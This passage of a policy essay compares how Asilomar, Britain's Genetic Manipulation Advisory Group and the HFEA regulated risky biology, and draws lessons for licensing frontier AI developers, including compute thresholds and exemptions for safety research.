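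The scientists agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. These precautions included physical containment in secure laboratories and biological containment, championed by the biologist Sydney Brenner, which used weakened organisms that couldn't survive if they escaped. On the third evening the lawyers described who might sue the scientists after an accident, and Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to reach agreement. The next day all but four or five accepted a provisional statement, though many hadn't seen the final wording. James Watson, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA, voted against it.

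*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) presents Asilomar as proof that careful controls don't have to sacrifice progress, since decades of research followed without a documented public health incident. That record is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the controls prevented anything, since the United States began to relax them at the end of 1978 and no disaster followed. The most likely explanation is that most of the experiments were never very dangerous, though nobody could be sure of that in 1975.

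The state also helped scientists govern themselves. The day after the conference, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal money. A scientist who ignored the rules could lose a grant. Frontier AI companies don't depend on grants, so AI researchers couldn't enforce an agreement among themselves this way.

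Senator Edward Kennedy objected to how the scientists had decided. Stilgoe (2023), a professor of science and technology studies, recalls that Kennedy called their effort "commendable, but…inadequate" because the issues went far beyond their technical competence. "They were making public policy," Kennedy said. "And they were making it in private." He had a point, since the organisers left ethics and biological weapons off the agenda. The conference also never formally discussed an open letter from a group called Science for the People, which asked for public participation.

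Kennedy's bill to create a national commission died in a House committee, partly because two of its leading members disliked each other. In 1977 Congress considered sixteen bills on the subject and passed none. Issues in Science and Technology argues that many scientists used self-regulation to head off legislation. It could still be sincere, since Berg and his colleagues had stopped their own experiments before any politician asked them to.

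### Britain's Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group

Britain went further than Asilomar by giving non-scientists seats on its Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, which first met in December 1976. The group had eight scientific and medical experts, four members representing the public interest, four from the trade unions, two from industry and one from university management. Laboratories sent it their proposals, and it advised them which of four levels of containment to use. It judged cases one by one, much as the HFEA does now.

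The unions wanted seats because smallpox from laboratories had already killed people. In 1973 a technician at a London research institute caught smallpox, and two people visiting another patient in her hospital ward caught it and died. In 1978 a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham died of the disease. Huzair reports that an official inquiry found the university's smallpox laboratory hadn't complied with voluntary safety standards, although an expert advisory group had approved it for the work. This case gives more reason than Asilomar to doubt that experts will follow rules they have agreed among themselves.

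The group was secretive and kept to a narrow task. The Official Secrets Act bound its members until July 1978, and in 1979 a British geneticist said that the group reached decisions "with all the openness of a papal enclave". MPs were visibly shaken when one member told them that the group had agreed not to consider the social consequences of the science.

By then the pressure was to loosen the rules. American controls were easing, and British scientists and companies didn't want stricter ones. A new chairman, William Henderson, took over in January 1979, promised fewer delays, and refused the union members time to consult the people they represented. By March the group's criteria were close to the American ones. In 1984 a minister announced that the group would be abolished, saying that experts increasingly thought the hazards "though real, are less than had been feared" (Hansard's *Genetic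 manipulation advisory group*). Its successor had no members representing the public interest. But the new committee and the Health and Safety Executive later proposed tightening controls by requiring scientists to get permission for genetic manipulation experiments (Stewart's *U. K. Revises Rules on Gene Engineering*).

The group was probably right to relax its rules, but both evidence and competition influenced the decision, and outsiders couldn't tell how much each had counted. An AI regulator could avoid some of this doubt by stating in advance what evidence would justify weaker controls. It would also have to keep checking whether those controls were still adequate, because AI systems, unlike gut bacteria, become more capable every few months.

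### Asilomar for AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks, brought AI researchers and company leaders to Asilomar, in a deliberate reference to the earlier meeting there. They agreed on 23 principles, which later gathered more than 5,700 signatures. Under the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), developers should cooperate to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards", and systems designed to improve themselves recursively must be subject to strict safety and control measures.

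These aims were sensible and covered much of what worried governments in 2026. But the principles didn't define strict measures or specify who should check them. No funder made the principles a condition of its grants, as the NIH had done in 1975. Stilgoe thinks that the meeting was more inclusive than the first Asilomar but repeated some of its mistakes, and that the principles did little to make AI more ethical.

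AI researchers also have less power over their own work than Berg did. He ran his laboratory and could stop an experiment himself. A researcher at a frontier company can warn and argue, but executives decide what happens next, and the researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 believe they were dismissed for talking too freely to outsiders. The industry's self-regulation is therefore mostly regulation by employers. A law that protected researchers who spoke up would give them more freedom than most have now.

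### How embryologists came to want a regulator

British embryologists didn't campaign for a statutory licence at first, but their support for one grew when they saw that Parliament might forbid their work. Most of the peers and MPs who spoke in the debates after the Warnock committee's 1984 report opposed embryo research. That December, Enoch Powell introduced a bill that would have banned the research and required doctors to get a minister's authority for each woman's IVF treatment. It left out the licensing body that the committee had recommended. The government stayed neutral, as Thatcher (1985) explained in *Reply from the Rt Hon Mrs Margaret Thatcher MP to Constituents*.

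Peter Braude, Martin Johnson and Hester Pratt at Cambridge had just started a five-year research programme on human and animal embryos. The bill would have made much of it a crime. They wrote to newspapers, lobbied MPs and pressed the MRC for help. After MPs backed the bill in February 1985, scientists and doctors prepared briefings for its opponents and sat in the corridors of Parliament through the night to deal with amendments. The bill then ran out of time. Braude later called the campaign "an exhilarating and nervous time", according to the Progress Educational Trust's *How Did We Get Here?*.

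The MRC and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority in 1985, with money from the MRC's budget. It inspected centres and issued licences with no legal force. According to *Species Choice and Model Use*, applicants had to explain why they couldn't get the information from other species, and name an aim relevant to a clinical problem such as infertility or genetic disease. Scientists were applying an early form of the HFEA's necessity test to themselves five years before the 1990 Act.

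The Spectator (1986) complained that the medical bodies had "rushed" into a legislative vacuum and that embryo experiments were becoming accepted without Parliament's consent. The authority did serve the scientists' interests, but it also gave ministers a working example. When ministers consulted on a statutory version at the end of 1986, most respondents favoured the kind of body that the Warnock committee had proposed.

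The campaigners also needed public support. In November 1985 they formed a group called Progress, which came to put more weight on preventing genetic disease than on infertility. In a poll that April, support for embryo research had risen from 32 to 51 per cent when people considered that it might help eliminate such diseases. Ministers later drafted a bill that let MPs choose between strict licensing and a ban. Five days before the Commons voted in 1990, a London team announced the first pregnancy after an embryo test for a genetic disease, and MPs chose licensing.

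Licensing helped the science, and it also helped to win the vote in Parliament. *The embryo as moral work object* describes the creation of the HFEA as crucial to passing the Act, because it made research publicly accountable. MPs could vote for the research even if they distrusted the scientists. Devaney (2026), in *Regulate to Innovate*, adds that clear boundaries and an experienced regulator have helped to keep the settlement in place ever since.

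### Whether AI researchers face a similar threat

A developer can weigh a licence against the threat of a ban with a simple sum. Suppose that accepting a licence would lower the chance of a ban from p to q. It is then worth accepting if:

(p − q) × cost of a ban > cost of the licence

If a ban would cost a developer $100 billion and licensing would cost it $1 billion, licensing is worth the money if it cuts the chance of a ban by more than one percentage point. Embryologists had a clear reason to accept licensing in 1985, when a ban on their research failed only because Parliament ran out of time.

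AI researchers aren't in that position yet. The superintelligence bills of 2026 have supporters in both countries, but neither has come close to a vote of 238 to 66. More than 100,000 people have signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it. But the statement can't force a laboratory to close, and frontier companies have far more money for lobbying than three scientists at Cambridge had.

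In June 2026 the Trump administration suddenly imposed the export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from the public, then rescinded the controls by the end of the month. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis. Under a licensing law, the company would at least have known what it had to prove and where it could appeal. Anthropic's chief executive proposed mandatory testing by outsiders that month, though he was responding to an earlier executive order on voluntary reviews, not to the export controls.

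*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft bill that would require the largest developers to publish safety plans and undergo outside audits twice a year. In return, for three years states could not pass their own laws on developing models. Companies may accept a national rule more readily if it protects them from fifty different state rules. In Britain, where there are no rival state laws and ministers don't want to legislate, a regulator would have less to offer them.

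After a serious accident, it might be too late for AI researchers to strike a bargain like the one embryologists got in 1990. The embryologists had six years between the Warnock committee's report and the Act to show that they could work under a licence, and nobody had died in their experiments. AI researchers who want the same chance would do well to set up a voluntary licensing body now, with outside members and a public record of its refusals.

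### Exemptions for small projects and safety research

A compute threshold would already spare nearly all university work. Lawmakers should still not exempt universities as a group, just as the HFEA does not exempt academics. Mark and Scher argue that approval has to cover academia as well as industry, because a model is just as dangerous when a university builds it. An exemption would also encourage companies to fund university laboratories and run their riskiest experiments there under the university's name.

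Developers could evade even a threshold based on size. For example, a developer could split a run of 9 × 10^25 operations into ten stages of 9 × 10^24, each below a limit of 10^25, with each stage continuing from the weights of the last. The law should therefore count all the computation that went into a model, whoever paid for it. But a strict count would require a student to apply for a licence to retrain a powerful open-weight model for a few hours, because the model's original training would exceed the limit by itself. It would be fairer to exempt small changes unless they remove safeguards or add a dangerous skill.

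Safety research needs different treatment, because some of it requires the most capable models and deliberately provokes bad behaviour. But a complete exemption would be easy to abuse. A company could train a model to break into networks and say that it was studying defence. Even if that were true, good intentions wouldn't make the experiment safe, as Berg's work with a tumour virus showed.

A fast approval process would help honest safety researchers more than an exemption would. They could run most experiments in a test environment that the regulator had already approved, and the regulator could promise a decision within ten working days on anything riskier. If it missed the deadline, it should have to explain why in public, but the experiment shouldn't go ahead automatically.

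Anyone who used this faster route could also be required to share their safety findings with other developers, leaving out details that would help an attacker. A team that really wanted to make AI safer would lose little, but a company using safety as a cover for product development would have to give its competitors some of what it had learned.
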